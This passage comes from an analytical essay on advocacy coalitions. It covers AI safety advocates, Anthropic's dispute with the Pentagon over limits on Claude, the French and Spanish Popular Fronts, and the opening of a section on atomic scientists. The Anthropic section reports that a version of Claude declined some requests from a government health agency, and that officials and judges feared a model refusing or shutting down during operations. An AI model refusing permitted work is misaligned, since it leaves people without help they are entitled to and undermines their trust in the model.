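Burnham's response was weaker as law. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for an international agreement in 2027, including human control, openness about risks and independent checks on developers. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. But he only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. The binding measure in the same announcement was a cybersecurity bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. In Britain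 too, the government was ready to legislate against attackers but still relied on persuasion with developers who might lose control of their own systems.

### The five questions

Safety advocates, the smaller partner, wanted governments to test frontier models before release for loss of control as well as misuse, and to act on the results. By September 2026 they were asking for a binding law that required this, with independent audits and published rules. The security agencies wanted early warning of models that could help attackers, and time to repair their own systems. They may have had another motive, since DLA Piper suggests that agencies could use unreleased models themselves. The White House wanted these benefits without slowing American companies.

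The agencies got a classified testing process, an NSA director who decides which models count, and a route to early access, but not the power to require that access. The advocates got compulsory reports, which ended after fifteen months, and a British institute that does much of the research they care about. In the United States they also got outside auditors on paper and a possible duty to report incidents. Gamson would probably have called the American result in 2023 and 2024 co-optation, when safety researchers had posts in government but no lasting rule. Even those posts had lost much of their value by late 2026.

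By relying on presidential power and a defence law, the advocates gained speed but built no support in Congress that could have protected the result. That was their largest sacrifice, though they may not have noticed making it. The link to a single foundation also made it easy for opponents to describe testing as a project of wealthy "doomers", a word Sacks was still using in 2026. In Britain, other people lost out when the institute gave up its work on bias, and campaigners against discriminatory algorithms have less reason to defend the institute as a result.

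A researcher in either institute could resign, but the government would keep the institute and choose the replacement. The groups that signed the letters had accepted no posts, so they were freer to take their demands to Congress, the states and the public. Their position may also be improving. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration. A committee chairman can subpoena the testing framework, which more than two dozen organisations could only ask to see.

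## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2024 to 2026

Unlike groups that lobby for chip controls or safety tests, Anthropic had a product to sell to security agencies. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 to develop AI more safely than they expected its competitors to. By 2025 the American armed forces were using its Claude models for classified work, on terms that prohibited two uses. The Department of Defense accepted both limits for about two years. When it demanded their removal, Anthropic refused, and the Department tried to bar the company from all military supply.

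### Why a safety company sought defence work

In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. The three offered Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements of the same size that summer, so the Pentagon had other suppliers from the start.

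Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained that Anthropic did this work because he believes democracies need AI to defend themselves and to defeat autocratic adversaries. The company also agreed with the hawks on China. Amodei wrote that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it had argued for strong controls on chips.

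Money was part of the attraction, but $200 million was small for a company that investors valued at $380 billion by February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Influence probably mattered more. Anthropic has long argued that others will build powerful AI whatever it does, so cautious developers should be among the leaders. By the same reasoning, a military that is going to use AI should get it from people who study how it fails. Anthropic offered, for example, to help the Department make autonomous weapons more reliable, but the Department did not accept.

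### The two limits

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for the public. Military users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean those that select and attack targets with no human involvement. He did not object to the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, and he accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He objected that current models were too unreliable for the job and that nobody had yet built the necessary safeguards. Better technology could therefore remove much of his objection.

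The limit on domestic surveillance was more a matter of principle. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record reveals little, but an AI model could combine millions of them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei acknowledged that some of this may be legal, and blamed the law for not keeping up. His limit ruled out things the law allowed, so it was bound to conflict with a demand for "any lawful use".

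Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. Lin found that the company could not see what military users asked Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down once the Department had installed it. If an officer broke the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from news reports.

### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued an AI strategy that required a similar clause, allowing "any lawful use", in every contract for AI services. The strategy also ranked slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

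Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who now also sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Their exchanges were courteous, but both sides were also arguing their case in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on what democracies may do with AI. That month the armed forces reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays Al Jazeera. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin's ruling does not name the operation. Amodei had told the Department before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object to it.

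Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The supply-chain risk label is meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that its product was indispensable.

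The Department said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the demand "a simple, common-sense request" in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Department's latest compromise came with "legalese" that would let it disregard the safeguards at will. Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February.

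The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Department and others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company. Taken literally, the ban would have made Amazon choose between its military customers and Anthropic, in which it had invested heavily.

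Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department within hours of the break. In July it published the principles behind its defence work. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and "high-stakes automated decisions". On paper, the first two match Anthropic's two limits.

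The Department may have accepted from OpenAI what it had just refused Anthropic because the parties understood the same words differently. Parnell had written, in a post quoted by DW, that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. An official who believes that can sign a promise not to do it and still keep the right to every lawful use, including buying the records that worried Amodei. The Department may also have objected to Anthropic as a supplier at least as much as to its terms.

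Amodei gave versions of both explanations in a leaked memo to his staff. He wrote that the Department disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for holding to its limits. He also called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer, but he was right to look past the list of prohibited uses. The protections depend on who decides whether a given use is prohibited. OpenAI wrote in its principles that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", which suggests that the Department makes the final decision.

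Other suppliers seem to have asked for less. Hegseth told Anthropic that many of his other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and his January strategy required all suppliers to accept "any lawful use" in new contracts. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Department was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other companies' models.

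### Why the Department objected

The Department's best argument is about who should govern the armed forces. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance into statute, and courts can enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. An aircraft maker does not get to approve each flight, and if a supplier can forbid a lawful mission, it is making military policy without answering to the public. The next supplier may also have scruples that safety advocates like much less.

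This argument also has a practical version. Michael testified that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic probably meant this as a concession, but an officer in the middle of an operation would see it as having to ask a company in San Francisco for permission.

The Department also feared that Claude might refuse requests. In 2025 a version of Claude had declined some from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A commander can't know in advance what else a model will decline, and people could die if it stops helping at the wrong moment. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration,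 argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but should not reserve control over lawful military uses of technology the armed forces depend on.

Cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not have solved this problem, because other suppliers build Claude into what they sell. Michael made this point in a November television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that weapons developers are the Department's supply chain and that Anthropic's terms would not let them do their work. He described those terms as forbidding weapons development and battlefield management, which is far broader than the two limits in Lin's account of the negotiations.

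### Why Anthropic refused

A manufacturer that knows its product is unfit for some purpose has a duty to say so, and normally may refuse to sell it for that purpose. Anthropic says it knows Claude is unfit for some uses. Language models make mistakes that their developers can't predict, and these matter most when the model acts without supervision. In an autonomous weapon, a mistake could kill the wrong people. Amodei told Michael that the limits were conclusions from testing the models, not an attempt to second-guess how the Department runs operations. He also offered several times to help the Department switch to another supplier.

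That offer weakens the argument about a supplier's veto, because a company willing to leave can't stop a mission for long. Lin accepted that the Department could buy its AI from whomever it liked. The question in court was whether the Department could also label Anthropic a danger to national security.

Anthropic said the label was punishment for speaking out, and a lot of evidence supports this. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". According to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed the company might sabotage its products.

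Anthropic and the Department both base their case on the unpredictability of models. Anthropic concludes that nobody should let Claude fire a weapon, while the Department concludes that Anthropic is a risky supplier. The Department's argument is too broad because it would also exclude OpenAI. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the Department conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect. The Department has a stronger argument that elected governments should set military policy, but that only justifies choosing another supplier. Lawfare argued that the designation was legally indefensible but acknowledged that Claude raised some worrying questions about a vendor's reliability.

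### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. One case went to Lin's court in San Francisco. The other went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, because the second law sends challenges there (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation made under the second law. It did not want judges managing how the Department obtained AI while the United States was at war with Iran, and it saw the harm to Anthropic as limited and financial. The two courts' final rulings also differed.

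| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who might create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the Department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of notice beforehand | Violated Anthropic's rights | Did not affect the outcome |
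| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The disagreement comes partly from the laws' wording. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage a military system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert attacks, not a company's open argument about its contract. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may sabotage, manipulate or extract data from such a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority took "manipulate" to mean little more than "operate" or "control". On that reading, Anthropic could be a risk because of how it had trained Claude, even if it meant no harm and could not alter the model afterwards.

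Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Rao joined. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him describing models that shut down unexpectedly during military operations as a "deeply sobering prospect". The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. Lin had given similar evidence very little weight, noting that the disease-control agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

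Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought section 4713, like section 3252, required malicious intent and so did not cover Anthropic. At the May hearing, she had seen no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Her reading seems more natural, since "manipulate" appears in a list that begins with sabotage. A reading that covered any supplier whose product might not do everything the Department wants would cover nearly every supplier.

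The courts disagreed about free speech for reasons that the wording of the laws can't explain. Lin thought the timing and the insults showed retaliation, while the majority saw an ordinary contract dispute. One reason may be that Lin was also ruling on Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went far beyond anything a contract dispute required. The government admitted that no law authorised the order to contractors. Politics may also have played some part. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* points out that Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin. But another Republican, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson.

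Both rulings remain in force. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors for their civilian work, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Department keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's main complaint, that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also argued that the Department had skipped the notice the law requires and that the majority had ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

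A week later Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, supported the request along with other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. The officials said Anthropic's position strengthened America's lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court.

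Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three is few cases to base a forecast on. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

### Contract terms as protection

Anthropic's limits held as long as the Department saw no reason to challenge them. Lin found no sign that anyone there had regarded the limits as a security risk before negotiations deteriorated. The contract failed because the Department asked for new terms and had enough power to punish a refusal, not because of a secret breach, as an advocate might have feared.

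The D.C. Circuit's ruling further weakens such terms. If it stands, a supplier that insists on a safety limit may lose both its own contract and its place in other companies' contracts, so a smaller company with the same doubts as Anthropic would probably keep quiet. Anthropic warned the court that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

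Rivals further reduced Anthropic's bargaining power. Claude was good enough that the Department reportedly kept using it in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, but the Department needed only about six months to replace it. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same two limits, with the same definitions, Hegseth would have had a much harder choice. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity.

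A law would avoid this problem because it would bind the Department no matter which company it bought from. OpenAI now says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. Advocates could hold it to that, though a company can support legislation in general and still oppose every specific bill.

### A divided security establishment

The former officials who backed Anthropic included senior figures. Panetta filed an earlier brief with the Institute for Security and Technology, and former civilian heads of the armed services filed another, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Small majorities in the think tank's survey of security practitioners had also favoured limits on lethal autonomy and mass surveillance.

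Serving officials were also divided, mostly according to what they needed. Those who wanted to find and repair software flaws kept working with Anthropic on Mythos. Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May, while his Department was defending the blacklist in court. But the officials working with Anthropic had no need to defend its two limits, which did not restrict their own work, and they could leave the dispute over weapons to Hegseth.

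An ally elsewhere in the security establishment is therefore useful, but may be little help on the main issue. Former officials can speak freely and impress a judge, but they no longer have the authority to sign contracts.

### How far this applies to an advocacy group

Anthropic was in a strong position to refuse the Pentagon. It told Lin's court that the government's measures might cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but it still raised about $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public that November. The armed forces were using its product, and it had lawyers who could fight in two courts at once. An advocacy group has none of these advantages. A ministry that tires of one can stop inviting it to meetings, without needing six months to replace it.

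A group with no government contracts has less for officials to take away, and it might find retaliation easier to prove. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, but ruled against the company because the Department could point to a refused contract term. Officials who punished a group that had never been a supplier would need a different excuse.

Advocates should also be careful about treating Anthropic as their representative. It accepted offensive cyber operations and partly autonomous weapons, which the Future of Life Institute, for one, would find hard to support. Neither limit covered the building of ever more capable models, which is Anthropic's business and what worries many advocates most.

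### The five questions

Anthropic, the smaller partner, wanted to sell Claude to the armed forces, influence how they used AI, and keep Claude out of mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Both limits were in its terms from the beginning, before the deal failed. The Department wanted to use the best available models for every lawful purpose and did not want any supplier to be able to refuse.

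The Department used Claude for about two years, including in wartime, and then got replacements from companies that objected less. It lost a model it admired and some credibility in Lin's court. Anthropic kept its limits on its own product, but nothing in the outcome stops the Department from using another company's model for the purposes those limits rule out. In Gamson's terms, the result was pre-emption if the limits in OpenAI's contract bind the Department, and closer to collapse if they only restate what the law already forbids.

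Before the break, Anthropic allowed the military uses that its public terms forbade, and later agreed to drop all but two of the remaining restrictions. It then lost the contract and an unknown amount of other business. It kept its freedom to criticise the Department, which probably hurt it more than keeping the two limits did.

Anthropic could leave, and said so repeatedly, but the Department threatened to force it by law to stay and then tried to ruin its business with others. Anthropic had enough outside leverage, through its money, its other customers and the courts, to survive but not to change the Department's policy. By June the government was also using export law to put pressure on the company.

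## The Popular Fronts in France and Spain, 1934 to 1939

The Popular Front was the original broad-front policy, in which communists, socialists and liberals allied despite their differences to keep fascists out of power. These alliances won elections in Spain in February 1936 and in France that spring. French workers gained a shorter working week and paid holidays, but soon lost some of these gains. In Spain, the POUM, a small Marxist party opposed to Stalin, signed the pact in January 1936, but by the summer of 1937 it was illegal and Soviet agents had murdered its leader.

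### What the members postponed

For years the Communist International, which directed communist parties abroad from Moscow, had treated moderate socialists as little better than fascists. Communists and socialists in Germany were still fighting each other when Hitler took power. In France they began to work together in 1934, after far-right leagues rioted outside parliament in Paris, and the International adopted cooperation as the policy for all its parties in the summer of 1935.

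Georgi Dimitrov, the Bulgarian who became head of the Communist International in the summer of 1935, set out the terms in *The Fascist Offensive and the Tasks of the Communist International* (1935). His only condition was that the partners act together against fascism, employers' attacks on workers and the threat of war. To socialists who suspected the communists of wanting a dictatorship, he answered, "We make no such proposal now." He said openly that workers would defend their present interests so as to be better placed for revolution later, and that communists would keep organising independently in the meantime. The policy also suited the Soviet government, which wanted allies against Germany. According to a university introduction to another translation of the speech, *The United Front of the Working Class Against Fascism* (1935), it aligned communist parties more closely with Soviet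 foreign policy.

In France the socialists postponed socialism, and the Radicals, a moderate party of small business and farmers despite their name, put aside their dislike of relying on Marxist votes. The joint programme of January 1936 was modest enough for all of them to accept. Writing from the far left, Naville (1936) complained in *Que signifie le programme du Front populaire ?* that Radical ministers and communists had both approved all of it, and that nothing in it really served the workers.

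The Spanish parties signed their pact the same month. Under the text reproduced in IES Abastos' *Comentario de texto*, each kept its own doctrines, and the left-wing republicans would govern with the workers' parties' support. The programme included an amnesty, self-government for Catalonia, and faster reform of land and schools, according to Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's *Elecciones febrero 1936 victoria Frente Popular*. Socialists, communists and the POUM all signed, so all three put off the revolution they believed in. The CNT, the anarchist trade union federation, stayed out, and two days before the election its newspaper told readers that a worker who votes is always the parties' guinea pig.

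### France: the election and the strikes

The three main parties of the French Popular Front won 332 of the 612 seats in the elections of April and May 1936. They had agreed that their weaker candidates would stand down in the second round in favour of the strongest. This helped the communists most. Their share of the vote rose from about 8 to 15 per cent, but their seats rose from 12 to 72. The Radicals, who were the least enthusiastic of the three about social reform, lost 46 seats and so had the most reason to regret the alliance.

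Léon Blum, the socialist leader, became prime minister on 4 June. The communists supported his government but took no posts in it. By then strikes had spread across the country, and workers were occupying their factories. On 7 June the employers' confederation and the main union federation, the CGT, signed an agreement at the prime minister's residence, the Hôtel Matignon. Employers agreed to bargain collectively, to accept delegates elected by the workers, and to raise wages by 7 to 15 per cent. Parliament then limited the working week to 40 hours without loss of pay and gave workers two weeks of paid holiday.

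The communist leader Maurice Thorez told strikers on 11 June that "one must know how to end a strike" once they had won their main demands. The International Communist Current, a far-left group that quotes the speech, regards it as a betrayal. But Thorez asked workers to stop after the employers had signed an agreement, which is much better than asking them to stop in return for a promise.

Many on the French left give the strikes most of the credit. Reme, in *La véritable histoire des 40 heures*, argues that the Popular Front's programme had never motivated the workers, who wanted unity against austerity and unemployment. A bill in the French Sénat in 1979–80 stated that the strikes led to the 40-hour law and that the law was not in the original programme. This is broadly right, since the parties had promised a shorter week but had not said how short.

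The employers gave way before parliament had voted on anything, which supports the same view. However, workers occupied the factories just after an election that gave them reason to expect the new government would not send in troops. They also needed a parliament willing to turn their demands into law. The coalition therefore made the strikes safer and their results more lasting, while the strikes decided how much the workers got. Without the strikes, Blum would probably have begun with the much vaguer programme he was elected on.

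### The French retreat

Employers and investors soon recovered. A Japanese study of French social policy, *1936年のフランス社会政策（1）*, describes how prices rose steeply while the owners of capital hoarded gold and moved money abroad. From the autumn, employers' groups also tried to win back what they had conceded, an effort they called revenge for Matignon. At the end of the year, the government introduced compulsory arbitration of labour disputes. Unions had long opposed this as a threat to the right to strike, but the CGT's leaders now asked for it because they feared the coalition would otherwise split.

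Blum announced a "pause" in the programme in February 1937, and his government fell in June. Édouard Daladier, the Radical leader who had marched beside Blum and Thorez in 1935, became prime minister in 1938 and relaxed the 40-hour week by decree that November. The CGT's general strike on 30 November failed. *Juin 36* (Danos and Gibelin, 1972) treats that strike as the end of the coalition. The paid holidays survived, but the 40-hour law had a poor record. The Senate bill attributes this to the Second World War and reconstruction, although Daladier had weakened the law before the war began.

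Both the unions and the investors had outside leverage, but the investors could use theirs for longer and with less sacrifice. The unions had won by striking, which they could not do every month, while investors could keep their money abroad for as long as they disliked the government. The CGT then weakened its own leverage by accepting arbitration to protect the coalition.

### Soviet arms and the Spanish communists

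Spanish generals rebelled in July 1936, and Germany and Italy were soon arming them. The Radicals and the British opposed French help for Spain's Popular Front government, and Blum's own Popular Front government joined Britain in an embargo. According to Military History Online's *Failures of Democracy Led to the Rise of Communism*, only Mexico and the Soviet Union openly helped the elected government's side, known as the Republic. Mexico could not send much.

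Kowalsky (2014) finds that Stalin did not approve military aid until mid-September, nearly two months into the war. Gateway to Russia's *Why did the Soviet Union fight in the Spanish Civil War?*, a Russian state-funded account, reports that the first ship carrying Soviet arms reached Cartagena on 12 October and that 66 docked during the war. The Republic paid in cash, so it was a customer as well as an ally, but it had nowhere else to buy arms.

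The Spanish Communist Party had won only 17 of the 473 seats in parliament that February, but it now got the credit for Soviet tanks and aircraft. Ministers who wanted more Soviet arms had good reason to keep the party happy. It also called for a regular army and the protection of small property, which appealed to officers and shopkeepers who feared the anarchists.

The POUM was the first to suffer. Its leader, Andreu Nin, had joined the government of Catalonia in the autumn. His party was publicly denouncing the Moscow trials, where Stalin was having old Bolsheviks condemned as traitors. Preston (2017), in *George Orwell's Spanish civil war memoir is a classic*, calls these criticisms entirely justified, but says other parties saw them as undermining relations with the Republic's only powerful ally. On 16 December, two months after the first ship docked, the Catalan government dropped Nin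 to secure Soviet deliveries.

### Barcelona in May 1937

The CNT was much harder to remove. In July 1936 its members did much of the fighting that defeated the army in Barcelona. They then took over factories, transport and the telephone exchange, but left the Catalan government in place. *Mayo de 1937. Estalla Barcelona* (Asamblea Digital, 2020) cites the historian Helen Graham, who thinks the victory made the anarchists overestimate their strength. The anarchists agreed to dissolve the revolutionary committees and join the Catalan government, and that autumn four of them became ministers of the Republic.

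By the spring of 1937 Barcelona was short of food. Some 300,000 refugees had arrived, and women queued for bread. Joan Comorera, who led the Catalan communists and ran the food supply, favoured a free market, while anarchist patrols seized hoarded food and handed it out. On 3 May armed police tried to take the telephone exchange from the workers' committee that ran it. A general strike followed, and barricades went up overnight.

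*In and Against the State* (Evans, 2022) reconstructs what the anarchists did next. About 7,000 armed people took to the streets, compared with perhaps 2,000 activists who mobilised against the army the previous July. The government soon held only a handful of buildings in the city centre. A committee led by Julián Merino, secretary of the transport workers' union, told neighbourhood groups to prepare to march on the police and communist headquarters. Anarchists in the castle above the city had aimed their artillery at the seat of the Catalan government.

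The order to attack never came. Juan García Oliver, an anarchist who was now the Republic's minister of justice, hurried to Barcelona and asked both sides over the radio to put down their weapons and embrace. The fighters were astonished and stayed where they were. Evans thinks the CNT's regional leaders quietly stopped them by adding their own delegates to Merino's committee until it no longer favoured an attack. The records leave some of this uncertain. On 7 May, with the anarchist ministers' approval, police reinforcements began to arrive from Valencia, the seat of the Republic's government. By then at least several hundred people were dead.

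The communists used the crisis to bring down the prime minister, Francisco Largo Caballero, a socialist who had refused to ban the POUM. The CNT lost its posts in both governments, police arrested thousands of its members, and the authorities dissolved the anarchist patrols. In June Largo Caballero's successor, Juan Negrín, let the ban on the POUM go ahead. Police arrested its leaders, and Soviet agents murdered Nin. During the May fighting, communists and police had taken Camillo Berneri from his flat and shot him dead. Berneri was an Italian anarchist who had just written an article defending the POUM. In October 1938 a Republican court cleared the POUM's surviving leaders of spying for the fascists but imprisoned most of them for their part in the May events.

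### Was the revolution sacrificed?

George Orwell, who had fought in a POUM militia, described these events in *Homage to Catalonia* (1938). He thought the communists were suppressing a workers' revolution and that this would damage the war effort. Burnett Bolloten, a journalist who spent decades on a history of the war, made the fullest case that the communists led a counter-revolution inside the Republic. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's notice for *Spain Betrayed*, a collection of Soviet documents, goes further and claims Moscow wanted to run Spain's economy, government and armed forces. The collection itself is more careful, as The New York Review of Books noted, and promises "not startling new revelations" but a fuller understanding.

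Preston and Graham reply that the Republic was fighting a modern war and needed one army and one government. Preston estimates that the revolutionaries kept 60,000 rifles in Barcelona and would neither hand them over nor take them to the front. In March several hundred anarchists had left the front with their weapons because they objected to joining a regular army. He argues that to win in May, the anarchists would have had to recall their troops from the Aragon front and then fight the Republic and Franco at once. Orwell partly came to agree, writing in 1942 that the fascists won "because they were the stronger". Independent Labour Publications' *Five Misrepresentations of Homage to Catalonia* adds that even in 1938 he had not blamed Stalin for the Republic's defeat, which had yet to happen, and had hoped that his pessimism was wrong.

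Preston is persuasive about the rifles, because an army can't plan an offensive if units may go home when they disagree with it. But discipline did not require murdering Nin or Berneri, and imprisoning experienced fighters was unlikely to strengthen the army. Evans also doubts that the communists' economic policy served the war, since a free market in food helped hoarders at least as much as soldiers. He quotes a 1981 essay in which Preston himself regretted that socialists and communists had given "short shrift" to more flexible revolutionary policies, partly because of Soviet foreign policy.

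The Republic lost in 1939 despite the sacrifice, but that doesn't show that a revolutionary war would have gone better. Berneri, for example, had proposed offering autonomy to Morocco, where Franco recruited many of his best troops. Nobody tried it, and Franco would still have had German aircraft.

### Suppliers and leverage

In Spain, dependence on a supplier seems to have mattered more than a party's size, and in both countries outside leverage seems to have mattered more than a shared programme. The POUM had signed the pact, but this did not protect it. The CNT had not signed, but it won four ministries because it had armed members and controlled much of industry. The Communist Party was small in 1936, but it had the backing of the Soviet Union, the only foreign government that would sell the Republic heavy weapons.

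The historians' evidence supports this explanation better for the POUM than for the anarchists. Liberals, moderate socialists and Catalan nationalists all wanted to restore the police and protect property, and would have wanted this even without Soviet shipments. Evans, who has no sympathy for the communists, found that the raid on the telephone exchange was the fourth such attempt and not a Soviet plot to start a battle. Even Bolloten doubted that those responsible for the raid expected so large a reaction. Soviet influence is clearer in the choice of victims. *Stalin Spain and the Making of a Warlord* (2023) describes how the politics of Stalin's Great Terror came to Spain with the arms. Local rivalries alone can't explain why anyone who defended the POUM was labelled a "Trotskyist" and hunted down.

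Supplying arms gave Moscow enough influence to get a weak party expelled, but not to choose every policy. A court that Moscow supposedly controlled rejected the spying charge against the POUM. In *The Soviet Union and the International Brigades, 1936–1939*, Kowalsky (2006) judges the Soviet Union's whole effort to project power into Spain an over-ambitious failure.

The anarchists' defeat also shows that leverage does little good if the people who hold it won't use it. On 4 May the CNT could probably have taken Barcelona. Its leaders had been in government for six months and judged the rising as ministers would. They also had an excellent reason to hold back, because Franco's army was in Aragon. But they could still have asked for something before the barricades came down, such as a guarantee against arrests or control of the telephone exchange. They didn't, and after their members went home,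 the police began arresting them.

### The five questions

| | French communists and unions | CNT | POUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the smaller partner want? | Protection from fascism; better pay and conditions | Workers' control of industry; an armed working class | A workers' revolution during the war |
| What did the larger partner want? | A stable left-wing government and limited reform | A regular army, a single police force and secure property | The same, and Soviet arms |
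| What did each get? | Workers got the June laws, later weakened; Blum got a majority for a year | The CNT held ministries for six months; the state regained control | The POUM briefly held a Catalan post; the Republic kept its supplier |
| What did the smaller partner give up? | Revolution for the time being; later, some freedom to strike | Its committees and its refusal to govern | Its opposition to electoral pacts with liberals |
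| Could it leave? | Yes, and it could strike | Only by fighting its allies during a war | Yes, but nobody needed it to stay |

Gamson would have counted the French result as a full response, since employers recognised the unions and the workers gained new advantages, though they lost some of these within three years. The CNT's time in government began as co-optation, and the anarchists had lost their ministries by the summer of 1937. The POUM's outcome was collapse. Its members were right about the Moscow trials, but they lost what little protection they had by saying so, because every other party in the coalition needed Soviet arms more than it needed the POUM.

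## The atomic scientists and the American state, 1945 to 1954

Unlike the POUM, the physicists who had built the atomic bomb had a skill their government badly needed. After Hiroshima they were also suddenly famous. Within a year they had helped defeat a bill the War Department wanted and pass another that put atomic energy under a civilian commission. By the end of 1954 the United States had about 1,700 nuclear weapons, and the commission had revoked the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

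### What the scientists wanted

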